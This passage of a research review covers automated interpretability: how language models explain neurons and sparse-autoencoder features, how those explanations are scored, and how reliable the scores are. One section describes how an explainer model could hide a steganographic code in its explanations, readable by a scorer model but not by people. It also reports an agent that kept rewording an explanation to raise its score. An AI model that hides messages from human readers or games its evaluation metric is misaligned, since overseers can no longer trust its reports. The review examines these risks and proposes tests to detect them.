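Known answers also let researchers compare an explanation with the truth instead of relying on a simulator. FIND, a benchmark by Schwettmann and colleagues, applies this idea more widely by testing explainers on functions with known descriptions. A related test suggests that an explainer can do well without experiments when a unit has a simple description. In *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language With Language Models*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues built functions that respond to text matching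 a known description, such as "contains sarcasm". Their explainer only summarised the phrases with the highest responses, yet it recovered 88% of the descriptions. With a lot of added noise, or a narrower choice of phrases, it still recovered about 67%. Atkinson and Feucht warn that these results may be too favourable, because the phrases came from the same dataset as the descriptions. Real neurons and features also rarely fit a single simple description.

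Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, apply the experimental approach to features of Google's Gemma 2 models. Their system, InterpAgent, starts with an explanation that a language model wrote from the top examples. The same model then writes 12 texts that should activate the feature if the explanation is right, and 12 matched texts that should not. The system runs these texts through the subject and scores the explanation on seven measures, including versions of detection and fuzzing. Given the weakest results, the model proposes a new explanation, for up to four rounds. The system ranks all the explanations by their average position on the seven measures.

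For one feature, the first explanation was "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". The refined versions all added that the text was in informal French, which the first had left out. When two quite different explanations do about equally well, InterpAgent reports both. *NeuronScope* (2026) builds a multi-agent explainer for neurons with several meanings.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ran the system with three models. The last row of the table gives the expected result if the first explanation and the four refined ones were equally good.

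| Model writing the explanations | Features | First explanation ranked top | Refined explanation ranked top |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| Five equally good explanations | | 20% | 80% |

The last row is hard to reconcile with Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's conclusion that refinement consistently improves on the first explanation. Each feature has one first explanation and up to four refined ones, so a refined one should rank top about 80% of the time even if refinement achieves nothing. Gemini's result is almost exactly 80%. Claude's first explanation ranked top for 10 of 60 features, compared with the 12 expected by chance. GPT-4o mini's revisions were on average worse than its first attempt. If the system often stopped before the fourth round, the percentage expected by chance would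 be lower than 80%, but explanations from the fourth round ranked top for 13 to 23% of features, so the system must often have reached that round.

Even if a typical revision is no improvement, keeping the best of five explanations could still be worthwhile, as it was for Choi and colleagues. The rankings can't show how much better the top explanation is, and they come from the same measures the revisions were meant to improve. One of those measures, the fuzzing score, may even reward vagueness. As the paper defines it, the system marks random tokens in an active text, and an explanation scores higher when a model labels those tokens as the cause of the activation, so an explanation precise enough to rule them out would score lower.

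Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *Automating interpretability with agents*, made a cleaner comparison. They used one of Anthropic's smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, both in an agent with tools and in Delphi, EleutherAI's standard software, which writes an explanation in one go. The subject was Gemma 2 2B. The agent could test its own sentences on the subject, turn a feature up to see what the subject wrote, and score its draft explanations. Human interpretability researchers also explained the features, using similar tools. The table gives average percentage scores for 27 features.

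| Method | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi, one attempt | 85.1 | 78.8 | 87.5 | 83.8 |
| Agent with tools | 80.9 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 81.6 |
| Human researchers | 58.0 | 58.9 | 85.9 | 67.6 |

The agent and Delphi each had the best score on 13 features, and the humans on one. With so few features, the agent's 2-point deficit may be due to chance, but there is no sign of a gain. Each feature cost between $0.39 and $1.70, at least eight times what Choi and colleagues paid per neuron. Both the agent and Delphi scored lower than a simple script that tried several ways of writing an explanation and kept the one with the highest score.

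The agent did correct some individual mistakes. Delphi had explained one feature as active on the preposition "on", but the agent correctly found that it responds to nouns related to television. Parkhamchuk and Payne also found the agent's explanations shorter and easier to read than Delphi's, though neither quality counts toward the scores.

### What still depends on a strong model

If an explainer gets many attempts and a good scorer chooses between them, it only has to find the right description occasionally. Its strength then matters less, but it still matters because the scorer can only choose among explanations the explainer is able to write. In Choi and colleagues' fitted curves, each explainer approaches its own limit as the number of attempts grows. Training raised that limit, but extra attempts would not take an explainer past it.

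The scorer doesn't need to be a large model either. EleutherAI argues that less capable models can give reliable detection and fuzzing scores. At Transluce, explanations selected with an 8B simulator also beat the human explanations when a 70B simulator scored them. Anyone who can run the subject model can collect its true activations to train and check a scorer, without needing a stronger model to supply the answers.

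A more serious limit is that explanations score higher when the scorer can apply them easily. For one feature, the human researchers in Parkhamchuk and Payne's test wrote that it was active on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". Their explanation scored 59% on detection, while Delphi's, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the human explanations better because they cover weak activations and unusual cases, but they were judging by their own criteria. In Choi and colleagues' study, where the human could see the scores and revise explanations to improve them, the human's scores came much closer to the explainer's.

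The agent could also see its scores, which affected how it worked. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised its instructions, its explanations became more like Delphi's, which scored well. On one feature, it tested four theories and then reworded its explanation 45 times without running another experiment, for a gain of about 2%. It rarely used the tool for turning features up, because knowing a feature's effect on the output didn't improve its detection or fuzzing scores.

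Choi and colleagues see a similar risk in their own method, since a fine-tuned simulator could learn links between wording and activations that make no sense to a person. An explanation can also get a high simulation score without being faithful, as Huang and colleagues showed for GPT-2 XL. Choosing the highest-scoring of 25 explanations makes any such fault in the score matter more.

An explainer that runs experiments also has to plan them. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando expect weaker models to refine explanations less well, and their first-round results fit this. GPT-4o mini's first revision ranked top for only 6% of features in one layer and 9% in another, compared with 25% and 27% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 4 Sonnet, tested in only one layer, reached 17%. Claude Haiku 4.5 also had trouble planning. In long runs it lost track of early findings, and it kept refining poor hypotheses when it should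 have started again.

A stronger planner would probably make fewer of these mistakes, so tools may well widen the gap between weak and strong explainers. Neither study scores the final explanations of several models on the same scale, so we don't know how large that effect is.

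## How far can the measured gains be trusted?

Newer and stronger explainers probably write better explanations, since both people and scorer models did better with them. The size of the gains is much less certain, because it depends on which model does the scoring and which texts are in the test. Researchers who audited 300 of the highest-scoring explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons found frequent errors that the scores did not reflect.

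### How much of a score comes from the scorer

Paulo and colleagues measured the scorer's effect by giving the same explanations to three scorers. The median simulation score was 0.26 with Llama 3.1 8B, 0.29 with Llama 3.1 70B and 0.33 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This whole increase came from how well each scorer applied the explanations.

The table below combines these results with the simulation scores from the same paper's test of explainers. Combining them requires assuming that Llama 70B wrote the explanations in the scorer test and did the scoring in the explainer test. The one row of figures that the two tests share is consistent with this assumption. A dash marks a pairing with no reported score.

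| Explainer | Scored by Llama 8B | Scored by Llama 70B | Scored by Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | – | 0.26 | – |
| Llama 70B | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Claude | – | 0.30 | – |
| Human | – | 0.36 | – |

Replacing Llama 70B with Claude as explainer raised the median score by 0.01, while replacing it as scorer raised it by 0.04. If the two effects add up, switching to Claude for both jobs would raise the score by 0.05, and four fifths of that gain would come from the scorer. The exact split is uncertain because the medians are based on only about 100 features.

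The two roles are harder to separate for the 8B model, because its fuzzing and detection figures are the same in both tests. The simulation figures are safer to rely on because, although both medians are 0.26, their ranges differ, which suggests two separate runs. Using the 8B model in either role lowered the median simulation score by 0.03.

A stronger scorer does not raise every score. With Claude instead of Llama 70B, the median fuzzing score stayed at 0.76 and the detection score fell from 0.74 to 0.72. Paulo and colleagues attribute the difference to simulation being the more complex task. Detection scores also spread out more with Claude (the middle half ran from 0.58 to 0.87, compared with 0.63 to 0.85 with Llama), perhaps because Claude separates good explanations from bad ones more sharply. Claude's simulation scores also agreed better with the other measures, as expected if the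 stronger scorer makes fewer mistakes. Over 100 features, the rank correlation between simulation and fuzzing scores was 0.75 with Claude as the simulation scorer and 0.69 with Llama, and the correlation between simulation and detection scores was 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Llama.

A weak scorer can also hide an improvement in the explanations. As a scorer, Claude got 0.33 with the same explanations that gave Llama 70B only 0.29, so Llama was not using everything in them. Llama may have missed even more in Claude's explanations, which would partly account for the near-tie between the two models as explainers. The missing result for Claude as both explainer and scorer would help settle this. If the effects simply add up, that score should be about 0.34, and a much higher one would mean that the Llama scorer had hidden a real difference. However, the same Llama scorer got 0.36 with the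 human's explanations, so its score can rise when the explanations are better.

The original OpenAI work already had this problem. According to Atkinson and Feucht, even its best simulators had not reached human performance. Some of the low scores in that work therefore came from the simulator's limitations.

However, a fluent explainer and a capable scorer can't produce a high score when the feature has no describable pattern. As a control, Paulo and colleagues ran the pipeline on a sparse autoencoder with random weights. Its features had median scores of 0.55 for fuzzing and 0.54 for detection, barely above the 0.51 for mismatched explanations.

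### An audit of high-scoring explanations

Huang and colleagues tested whether a high score from GPT-4 means that an explanation is accurate. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. They treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron is active on every word or phrase that fits the explanation, and on nothing else.

Such a claim can fail in two ways, so the researchers tested each neuron with two sets of sentences. For the first set, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation, and the researchers put each into a sentence to see whether the neuron activated. For the second, they searched a large body of text for phrases that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each fit the explanation. They checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid, and left out the rest.

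Only 64% of the phrases that fit an explanation activated the neuron (precision), and only 50% of the phrases that activated the neuron fit the explanation (recall). The neuron explained as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday". The one explained as "years, specifically four-digit years" was active on 1959 but not 2003, and one explained as reflexive pronouns was active on "themselves" but not "herself".

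The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons scored 0, so GPT-4's explanations did contain information. But the F1 scores had a correlation of −0.1 with GPT-4's simulation scores, so the simulation scores didn't indicate which of these 300 explanations were more accurate. This doesn't show that simulation scores are uninformative in general, because all 300 explanations had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and correlations over such a narrow range are usually weak.

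The audit also counted any activation above zero in full, while a simulation score depends mostly on the strongest activations. This difference may explain some of the low recall, but it can't explain the low precision, because the precision failures are phrases on which the neuron was not active at all.

Huang and colleagues use a simple example to show how such errors escape a simulation score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", and its explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the explanation predicts is wrong. The usual test set has five top texts, all containing "2000", and five random ones. The error costs nothing unless "2001" turns up in a random text, and if a fraction n of all texts contain it, the chance of that is

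1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n

If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the explanation can get a perfect score about 99.5% of the time. Bills and colleagues gave a related warning when they published the explanations: an explanation only describes a correlation, so even a high-scoring one could do very badly on texts unlike those used to find it.

Huang and colleagues tested whether errors in single explanations cancel out over a group of neurons with similar explanations. They trained a simple linear classifier to recognise a concept from the activity of several neurons. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.73 with the 16 neurons whose explanations were closest to the concept and 0.69 with 16 random neurons, so choosing neurons by their explanations helped very little at that group size.

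The causal test gave worse results. It used concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations, which together account for about 80,000 of the GPT-2 XL explanations. Each concept came with tasks that the model always got right, such as converting two miles to kilometres, putting "play" into the past tense or naming the capital of Canada. The researchers ranked the neurons by how likely they were to carry the concept. They then replaced the activations of the top share of neurons with activations from a different prompt, and counted how often the answer changed to match that prompt.

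One study compared three rankings of neurons: one from GPT-4's explanations and their scores, one at random, and one from how closely each neuron's real activity followed the relevant words. For choosing which neurons to edit, the ranking from the explanations did no better than the random one on most tasks. It did somewhat better than random for numbers, but still far worse than the ranking from real activity.

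Part of the problem is the use of individual neurons as the unit of analysis. Even with the best ranking, Huang and colleagues had to change hundreds of neurons at once to have much effect, and they found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer. But that ranking used the same neurons and still found the ones that mattered, with its top 20% producing 80% of the effect in the first layer. Because it had the advantage of using activity on the test prompts themselves, it shows what was possible rather than what GPT-4 should have achieved.

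The audit tested one explainer, from 2023, and only on neurons, which are harder to explain than features. He and colleagues' generative accuracy test, which resembles the precision test, is the closest to a repeat with newer explainers. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better on it than GPT-4o mini, so some of the improvement shows up on the kind of test that GPT-4's explanations did badly on. But more than half of the sentences written from GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanations failed to activate the feature strongly enough.

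### What the strongest examples leave out

When explanations are both written and tested with the texts that activate a unit most, the test can miss that an explanation is too narrow. For the feature active on "buffer", an explanation written from the top texts scored 0.80 on fuzzing in Paulo and colleagues' test, which covers the whole range of activation strengths. An explanation that also mentioned "buff" and "Buffy" scored 0.95. If the test had used only top texts, the two explanations would have scored almost the same.

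The same pattern held over more than 500 features. Explanations written from top texts were better at ruling out inactive texts but missed more of the active ones, especially those with weak activations. The ranking depends on the measure. Explanations from top texts had the lowest median scores on fuzzing and detection but the highest on the embedding score (0.70, compared with 0.66 for explanations from randomly chosen active texts).

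Human judgements have the same weakness when people see only the strongest examples. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) studied this in image classifiers in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. Most earlier studies showed raters the images that activated a neuron most and asked how well the explanation fit them. This measures only recall, the share of activating images that an explanation covers, and only for the strongest activations, so "a photograph" would score highly for every neuron. Raters don't see weaker activations, which would show when an explanation is too narrow. They also don't see images that fit the explanation but leave the neuron inactive, which would show when it is too broad.

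Oikarinen and colleagues instead estimated the correlation between an explanation and a neuron's activity over all images in a dataset. Labelling every image would have cost about $600 for one explanation of one neuron. To cut this cost, they used SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, to guess which images fit the explanation. They sampled more of the images that seemed likely to affect the correlation, and gave those images less weight to correct for the extra sampling. This method needed about 30 times fewer labels for the same accuracy.

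Paid raters were also wrong about 13% of the time, which matters a lot for rare concepts. If 10 images in 1,000 show a lizard, raters with that error rate will correctly mark about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 129 others. The researchers therefore combined several ratings using Bayes' rule. One "yes" raises the probability that an image shows a lizard from 1% to only 6%, but three out of three raise it to 75%. Together, the two methods cut the estimated cost of their study from $108,000 to $720.

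On this fuller test, a method called Linear Explanations produced the best explanations overall. It describes a neuron as a weighted list of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", and it beat explanations written by language models, including those from MAIA, the agent that runs its own experiments on image models. SigLIP may have biased the comparison somewhat, since it supplied the labels for one version of Linear Explanations and a starting estimate for one way of combining the ratings. The result also comes from vision models, so it can't be applied directly to text models. Still, it shows that a capable language model with tools can do worse than a much simpler method when the scoring includes weak activations and false matches.

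Paulo and colleagues expect false matches to become a bigger problem for text features as dictionaries grow. Larger dictionaries have more specific features, so near misses are even rarer among random inactive texts. The researchers suggest taking inactive texts from similar features instead, and note earlier findings that many existing explanations can't tell such features apart.

### Could the explainer and scorer share a code?

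A score can also be too high because the scorer interprets an explanation in a way that a person would not. Vague wording causes a mild form of this problem. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of GPT-4's explanations. One explanation, "mentions of pizza and related food items", could cover all Italian food or only what goes on a pizza. Another, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", leaves it unclear whether a question mark counts. The scorer has to choose an interpretation, and if it is the same model as the explainer, or a closely related one, it may choose the intended meaning more often than a human reader would. The score would then overstate how much a person can learn from the explanation.

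In the extreme case, the explanation carries a hidden message. Researchers call this steganography. For example, an explainer might add an unnecessary adjective whenever a feature is active on the first word of a sentence. A scorer that had learned this pattern would predict the activations better, but a person would see only a slightly wordy description.

Bills and colleagues found that people preferred the higher-scoring explanations. People would have had no reason to prefer coded explanations, so the scores in that study probably didn't mainly reflect a code. Explanations that read well could still contain one, however. The finding is also limited to a model that was only prompted. GPT-4 had not been trained to raise its score on this task, so there was little pressure for a code to develop.

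Later methods, such as Choi and colleagues' training on the highest-scoring explanations, do create pressure toward a code that works for the simulator but not for people. Their explainer kept most of its lead over the human when the simulator was changed, which is some evidence against such a code. The pressure is stronger in Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, where an explanation counts as good if a second copy of the model can rebuild the activation from it.

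A direct test for coded explanations would be to have an unrelated model reword each explanation without changing its meaning, then score it again. An ordinary explanation should keep most of its score, and a coded one should lose it. Another test would be to have people predict activations from the explanations, as three people did in *C2R*, though people can do this only for a sample. *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark that uses a language model to judge explanations, notes that nobody could evaluate an explanation for every neuron even in GPT-2 XL.

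### What a clean comparison would hold fixed

To measure the effect of the explainer alone, an experiment must use the same subject model, units, example texts and number of attempts for every explainer. Using the same prompt, however, may favor one explainer over another, as Paulo and colleagues acknowledge for Claude. A fair alternative is to spend the same effort tuning each explainer's prompt, on units left out of the final test.

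The same several models should then score every set of explanations, and at least one of these scorers should come from a different family than all the explainers. This would fill in the empty cells of the table above. If the explainers rank in the same order under every scorer, the difference between them is probably in the explanations. If each explainer does best with a scorer from its own family, part of the difference comes from models in the same family interpreting explanations in similar ways.

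The test texts need to include some that activate the unit, across the whole range of strengths, and some that almost activate it. Huang and colleagues' method of writing sentences to fit each explanation is a good way to find near misses, but by itself it gives every explainer a different test. Pooling the sentences and scoring every explanation on all of them would solve this. It would also test overbroad explanations against counterexamples that were missing from their own sentences.

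Most studies have also used too few features to measure small gaps between strong explainers. In Paulo and colleagues' results for Llama 70B, the middle half of the fuzzing scores spans 0.19. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, the standard error of the median is about 0.008 over 500 features and about 0.018 over the 100 features that the human explained. The differences of 0.01 between Llama 70B, Claude and the human are therefore too small to interpret, but the 0.06 gap to the 8B model is large enough. Comparing explainers feature by feature, rather than by their medians, would make the test more sensitive. The test should also include several draws of example texts, since van der Ben and colleagues found that a new draw can change a feature's detection score more than a new explainer does.

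Cost is not much of an obstacle to fuzzing and detection scoring. At the prices Paulo and colleagues give for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scoring one explainer's work on 500 features, with 100 texts per feature, would cost about $31 for fuzzing and $28 for detection. Simulation would cost about $1,100, because its cheaper form needs token probabilities that the providers of the strongest closed models do not release. The expense matters because simulation is the measure on which the human was clearly ahead of the models, and so the one most likely to show whether a stronger explainer has caught up.

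## Are larger subject models harder to explain?

Explanations of single neurons score lower as the subject model grows. Scores for sparse autoencoder features rise with the subject's size, but they do so even when the subject has random weights and has learned nothing, so the rise is poor evidence that larger models are easier to explain. A larger subject also needs more features to describe it, and an average score over a sample of features doesn't show how much of the model the features leave out.

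### The fall in scores for neurons

Bills and colleagues found that explanations get worse as the subject model gets larger. Atkinson and Feucht call the decline steep, and OpenAI's announcement also reports that the method works poorly for larger models. Neither gives the size of the decline, so we can't predict from this result how well the method would explain a modern subject model, which may have hundreds of times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL.

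GPT-4, which explained the neurons of GPT-2 XL, was OpenAI's strongest model when the work came out. If it also explained the larger subjects, it was stronger than every model it explained, so the fall in scores would have to come from something about the neurons of larger models.

### Does depth account for the fall?

OpenAI suggested that larger models might score worse because later layers are harder to explain. Larger models usually have more layers. The smallest GPT-2, for example, has 12, and GPT-2 XL has 48. Atkinson and Feucht report that neuron scores fall from earlier layers to later ones. Extra layers could therefore lower a large model's average, but only if a neuron's score depends on how many layers come before it, rather than on its relative depth in the model.

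A larger model could score lower on average only because it has more layers, depending on how scores change from layer to layer. Suppose neurons in the first layer score 0.30 on average, and each later layer scores 0.005 less than the one before. A 12-layer model would average 0.27 and a 48-layer model 0.18, even though the first 12 layers would be equally easy to explain in both. If the score instead fell from 0.30 in the first layer to 0.065 in the last, however many layers there were, both models would average 0.18, and the number of layers would not explain any difference between their measured scores.

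OpenAI's suggestion therefore holds only if a layer's score depends on how many layers come before it, not on how far through the model it is. Comparing the same layer number in models of different sizes would test this. In the announcement, OpenAI describes depth only as a possible cause.

Later layers could be harder to explain because their units depend more on context. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) measured how widely a feature's activity is spread over different tokens, and found that in trained models the spread increased from layer to layer. An explainer can describe a feature that is active on one token by naming the token, but a feature that depends on context needs a more complicated description.

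However, the effect of depth differs between studies:

| Study | Units explained | Score | Change from early to late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | Neurons | Simulation | Falls |
| Singh and colleagues | Dictionary features of BERT, an early language model | Activation by texts written from the explanation | Falls |
| Paulo and colleagues | Features of Gemma 2 9B | Fuzzing and detection | Rises over the first few layers, then flat |
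| Paulo and colleagues | Features of Gemma 2 9B | Intervention | Rises |

If fuzzing and detection scores are flat after the first few layers, extra layers alone should not lower a model's average score. Depth could then explain the fall in simulation scores for neurons without predicting a similar fall for features. But the neuron and feature studies also use different scores, and the BERT result shows that features can also get harder to explain with depth. Intervention scores probably rise with depth because, as Paulo and colleagues suggest, later features are closer to the model's output and so affect it more directly.

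### Neurons and features rank the same models differently

The fall in neuron scores may have more to do with neurons than with large models. Paulo and colleagues used the same explainer and scorer for both neurons and features in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They counted only the 32 or 256 most active neurons at each token. Some features came from the output of the MLP, the part of each layer that contains the neurons. The rest came from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its result.

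| Subject and units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, top 32 neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 256 neurons | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 residual-stream features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 32 neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 256 neurons | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 MLP features | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 residual-stream features | 0.81 | 0.83 |

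Gemma is easier to explain than Llama if we compare their top 32 neurons, by 0.07 on fuzzing, but Llama is easier if we compare residual-stream features, by 0.05 on fuzzing and 0.09 on detection. Explanations of Llama's neurons scored no better than explanations of features from an autoencoder with random weights, yet Llama's features had the highest scores in the table. This gap between neurons and features isn't due to their coming from different parts of the model, since features of the MLP's output scored 0.24 higher on fuzzing than the neurons inside the MLP.

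The two subjects, Gemma and Llama, are almost the same size, so the table can't show the effect of subject size. It does show that subjects can differ for other reasons by about as much as 8B and 70B explainers do. A similar gap between a small and a large subject from different families could easily be unrelated to size.

Neurons may not have to score so badly. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which includes both of these subjects, disputes the advantage of features over neurons. OpenAI reported better explanation scores for subjects trained with a different activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's input into its activation.

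*Sparse Transformer* (2026) goes further and restricts how many neurons can be active at once. Explanations of 100 neurons in the sparse model had an average accuracy of 0.866, compared with 0.667 for an ordinary model of the same width. Since the widths match, the difference comes from the sparsity.

The ordinary models in that study also scored higher as they got wider, from 0.565 at the smallest width to 0.605 at four times that width and 0.667 at 32 times. Bills and colleagues found the opposite. The first two scores have overlapping margins of error, so the first increase may be due to chance. The models also differ mainly in width, whereas a larger model in an ordinary family usually has more layers and more knowledge as well. Extra neurons alone might make each neuron easier to describe by giving each item more room, while the other changes might make it harder.

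### Feature scores across one family of models

To isolate the effect of size, researchers need subject models that share a design and training data. Heap and colleagues used the Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on layers throughout each model and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored all the explanations. The main score, a version of fuzzing, was the probability that the scorer rated a correctly marked text above a wrongly marked one.

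Explanation scores increased with the size of the subject model, both for trained models and for versions of the same models with random weights. The increase alone therefore doesn't show that the features of larger trained models are easier to explain. The random versions of the smallest models scored clearly lower than the trained ones, but at 6.9 billion parameters the two sets of scores largely overlapped.

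Random weights can preserve information about which token the model is reading, so an autoencoder can find features active on a single word. Such features are easy to explain and score. Heap and colleagues found that features of the random models were usually active on only one or a few tokens and, unlike those of the trained models, did not become more varied in later layers. They also checked the method by giving a trained model random noise in place of each token's usual input. Scores fell to about chance, so the scorer was not passing every explanation.

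Heap and colleagues suspect that the increase with size comes from the autoencoders. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as there were numbers in the subject's activation list, so the dictionaries grew from about 33,000 features for the smallest Pythia model to 262,000 for the largest. With more features, each can be more specific, and text that activates a specific feature is easier to tell apart from random text. Paulo and colleagues also found that scores rose when they used a larger dictionary for the same subject, Gemma 2 9B.

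The alternative is to give every subject a dictionary of the same size. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) does this with Gemma 3 models of 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, using 16,384 features per layer. It examines how well explanations hold up when a text changes language, script or wording, and the pattern in its central analysis is the same at all three sizes. So at least one limitation of these explanations does not seem to depend on the subject's size. However, the study does not test whether average scores change with the subject's size, and a fixed dictionary probably captures less of a 27-billion-parameter model than of a 1-billion-parameter one.

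Without a series of this kind, comparisons between subject models are very unreliable. Van der Ben and colleagues scored features of one small Pythia model on four bodies of text, and the average simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705. Detection scores varied less, from 0.655 to 0.688. If one paper reports simulation scores for a small subject model and another for a large one, a difference of 0.1 could come entirely from the choice of text.

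### How much of the model the explanations cover

Even if every feature in a dictionary is explained accurately, the dictionary may miss much of what the model represents. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI studied this problem in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) and found that, with a fixed number of features active at each token, larger subject models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error. Enlarging the dictionary also reduced the error more slowly for larger subject models.

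Most results on autoencoder scaling come from keeping the subject model fixed and enlarging the autoencoder, as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out. Larger autoencoders recover more features and finer ones, but these results don't show how much harder a subject model becomes to explain as it grows.

The quality of explanations and their coverage need separate measures. Suppose a small model represents 100,000 distinct items, and its dictionary captures 80,000 of them. A larger model represents a million, and its larger dictionary captures 300,000. If explanations have a median fuzzing score of 0.76 in both cases, the two models appear equally well explained, but coverage is 80% for the small model and 30% for the larger one. Nobody knows how many items a real model represents, so researchers use reconstruction error as an indirect measure of what the dictionary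 misses.

Even features in the dictionary can be missing from the scores. In a sample of 10 million tokens, Paulo and colleagues found that 30% of the features in each layer of Gemma's 131,000-feature dictionary were active fewer than 200 times, and 15% were never active. In the 16,000-feature dictionary, only about 10% were that rare. The standard test needs 100 texts that activate a feature, and the explainer needs 40, so the rarest features are difficult or impossible to include. On text closer to the autoencoder's training data, the share active fewer than 200 times fell to 15%, and the share never active fell to 1%. Still, the published medians mostly describe the more common features, and a larger dictionary has more rare ones.

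For a very large subject model, reading the explanations is a bigger obstacle than the cost of writing them. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4. At the prices Paulo and colleagues estimate for Llama 3.1 70B, explaining that many features would cost about $3,200, and scoring them all by fuzzing would cost about $108,000. But a person who read ten explanations a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need 13 years to finish, so a model would have to do most of the reading as well as the writing.

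### Do larger models form clearer concepts?

Some researchers have suggested that models become harder to understand as they grow, and then easier, because weak models learn confused concepts and stronger ones learn concepts closer to those that people use. In the online discussion *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, the person who drew a well-known graph of this idea gives examples from image classifiers. A classifier of handwritten digits is easy to understand with no hidden layer and very hard to understand with one. AlexNet, a much larger classifier, has quite a few neurons that people can interpret. But the graph dates from about 2017, and its creator describes it as a vague intuition that may not be true.

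Other researchers expect larger models to be harder to explain, even one unit at a time. According to Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), the usual expectation is that a larger model packs more features into the same space, which makes them harder to separate. Paulo and colleagues expect difficulty because explaining a feature from its inputs means approximating the subject model's own computation. A third view is that interpretation works best within a range of capability and is harder both below and above it.

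Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, found support for both expectations in different neurons of the same models. They ran about 10 million tokens through pairs of separately trained models of similar size and correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other. They called two neurons Rosetta Neurons if each was the other's closest match. The language models came from four families and ranged from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters.

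Larger models had more Rosetta Neurons, but the number grew more slowly than the total number of neurons, following a power law with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. The largest models had about 2 million neurons, 50 times the 40,000 in the smallest. With these exponents, they would have only 7 to 15 times as many Rosetta Neurons, so the share of such neurons would be between a seventh and a third of that in the smallest models. Untrained models had very few matches and showed no such trend.

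The researchers then measured how selectively each neuron affects the tokens the model might produce next. A neuron is selective if it strongly favours a small set of tokens and has little effect on the rest. In the Pythia family, Rosetta Neurons were more selective in larger models than in smaller ones. The average selectivity of all other neurons fell slightly with model size and stayed near zero.

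Dravid and colleagues chose two neurons that were active on JavaScript code, only one of which was a Rosetta Neuron, and used each to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in several programming languages. The Rosetta Neuron had a nearly perfect F1 score of 0.98. The other scored 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 from random selection, because it was also active on related languages and general web code. An explainer that saw only JavaScript examples could have written "JavaScript code" for both neurons, but that explanation would have been right only for the Rosetta Neuron.

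Dravid and colleagues explain the split with a mathematical model of limited capacity. They rank the items a network could represent by importance, so that item r has an importance w proportional to r to the power −β, with β greater than 1. The number s measures how clearly a single neuron represents the item, and is 0 when the item appears only in a mixture. The model assumes that a network with N neurons maximises

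Σ w log(1 + s), subject to Σ s ≤ κN

where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that making an unclear item clearer is worth more than making a clear one clearer still. The solution is

s = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for items up to rank r₀, and s = 0 for the rest

The cutoff r₀ grows in proportion to N^(1/β). If β is 2, a network with four times as many neurons has twice as many items clear enough to produce a Rosetta Neuron. The share of Rosetta Neurons therefore halves, but the items that were already clear become much clearer, since 1 + s quadruples for each. The measured exponents correspond to β between about 1.4 and 2.

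This model could explain, without any effect of depth, why neuron scores fall as the subject model gets larger. A neuron that already scores near 1 gains little by becoming clearer, while mixed neurons make up a growing share and pull down the average. The best explanations could therefore improve while the average got worse. This link is untested, because Dravid and colleagues measured selectivity and did not score written explanations.

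The concepts also changed with model size. In larger Pythia models, Rosetta Neurons were active more often on code and mathematics than the amount of such text would predict, and less often on general prose and conversation. All the Pythia models had the same training data, so the larger ones had not seen more code. An explainer may need specialist knowledge to describe such neurons, even when each represents a single clear concept.

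### Models trained to use known concepts

The results so far come from models trained without regard to whether anyone could explain them. Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable language models, instead builds human-readable concepts into training. It labels the training data with more than 33,000 concepts and adds a module near the end of the model that splits each internal representation into three parts:

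representation = known concepts + discovered concepts + remainder

The known concepts come from the labelled list, the model learns the discovered concepts itself, and the remainder is whatever neither group captures. The module is trained to detect the labelled concepts, rebuild the full representation, and keep the two groups distinct.

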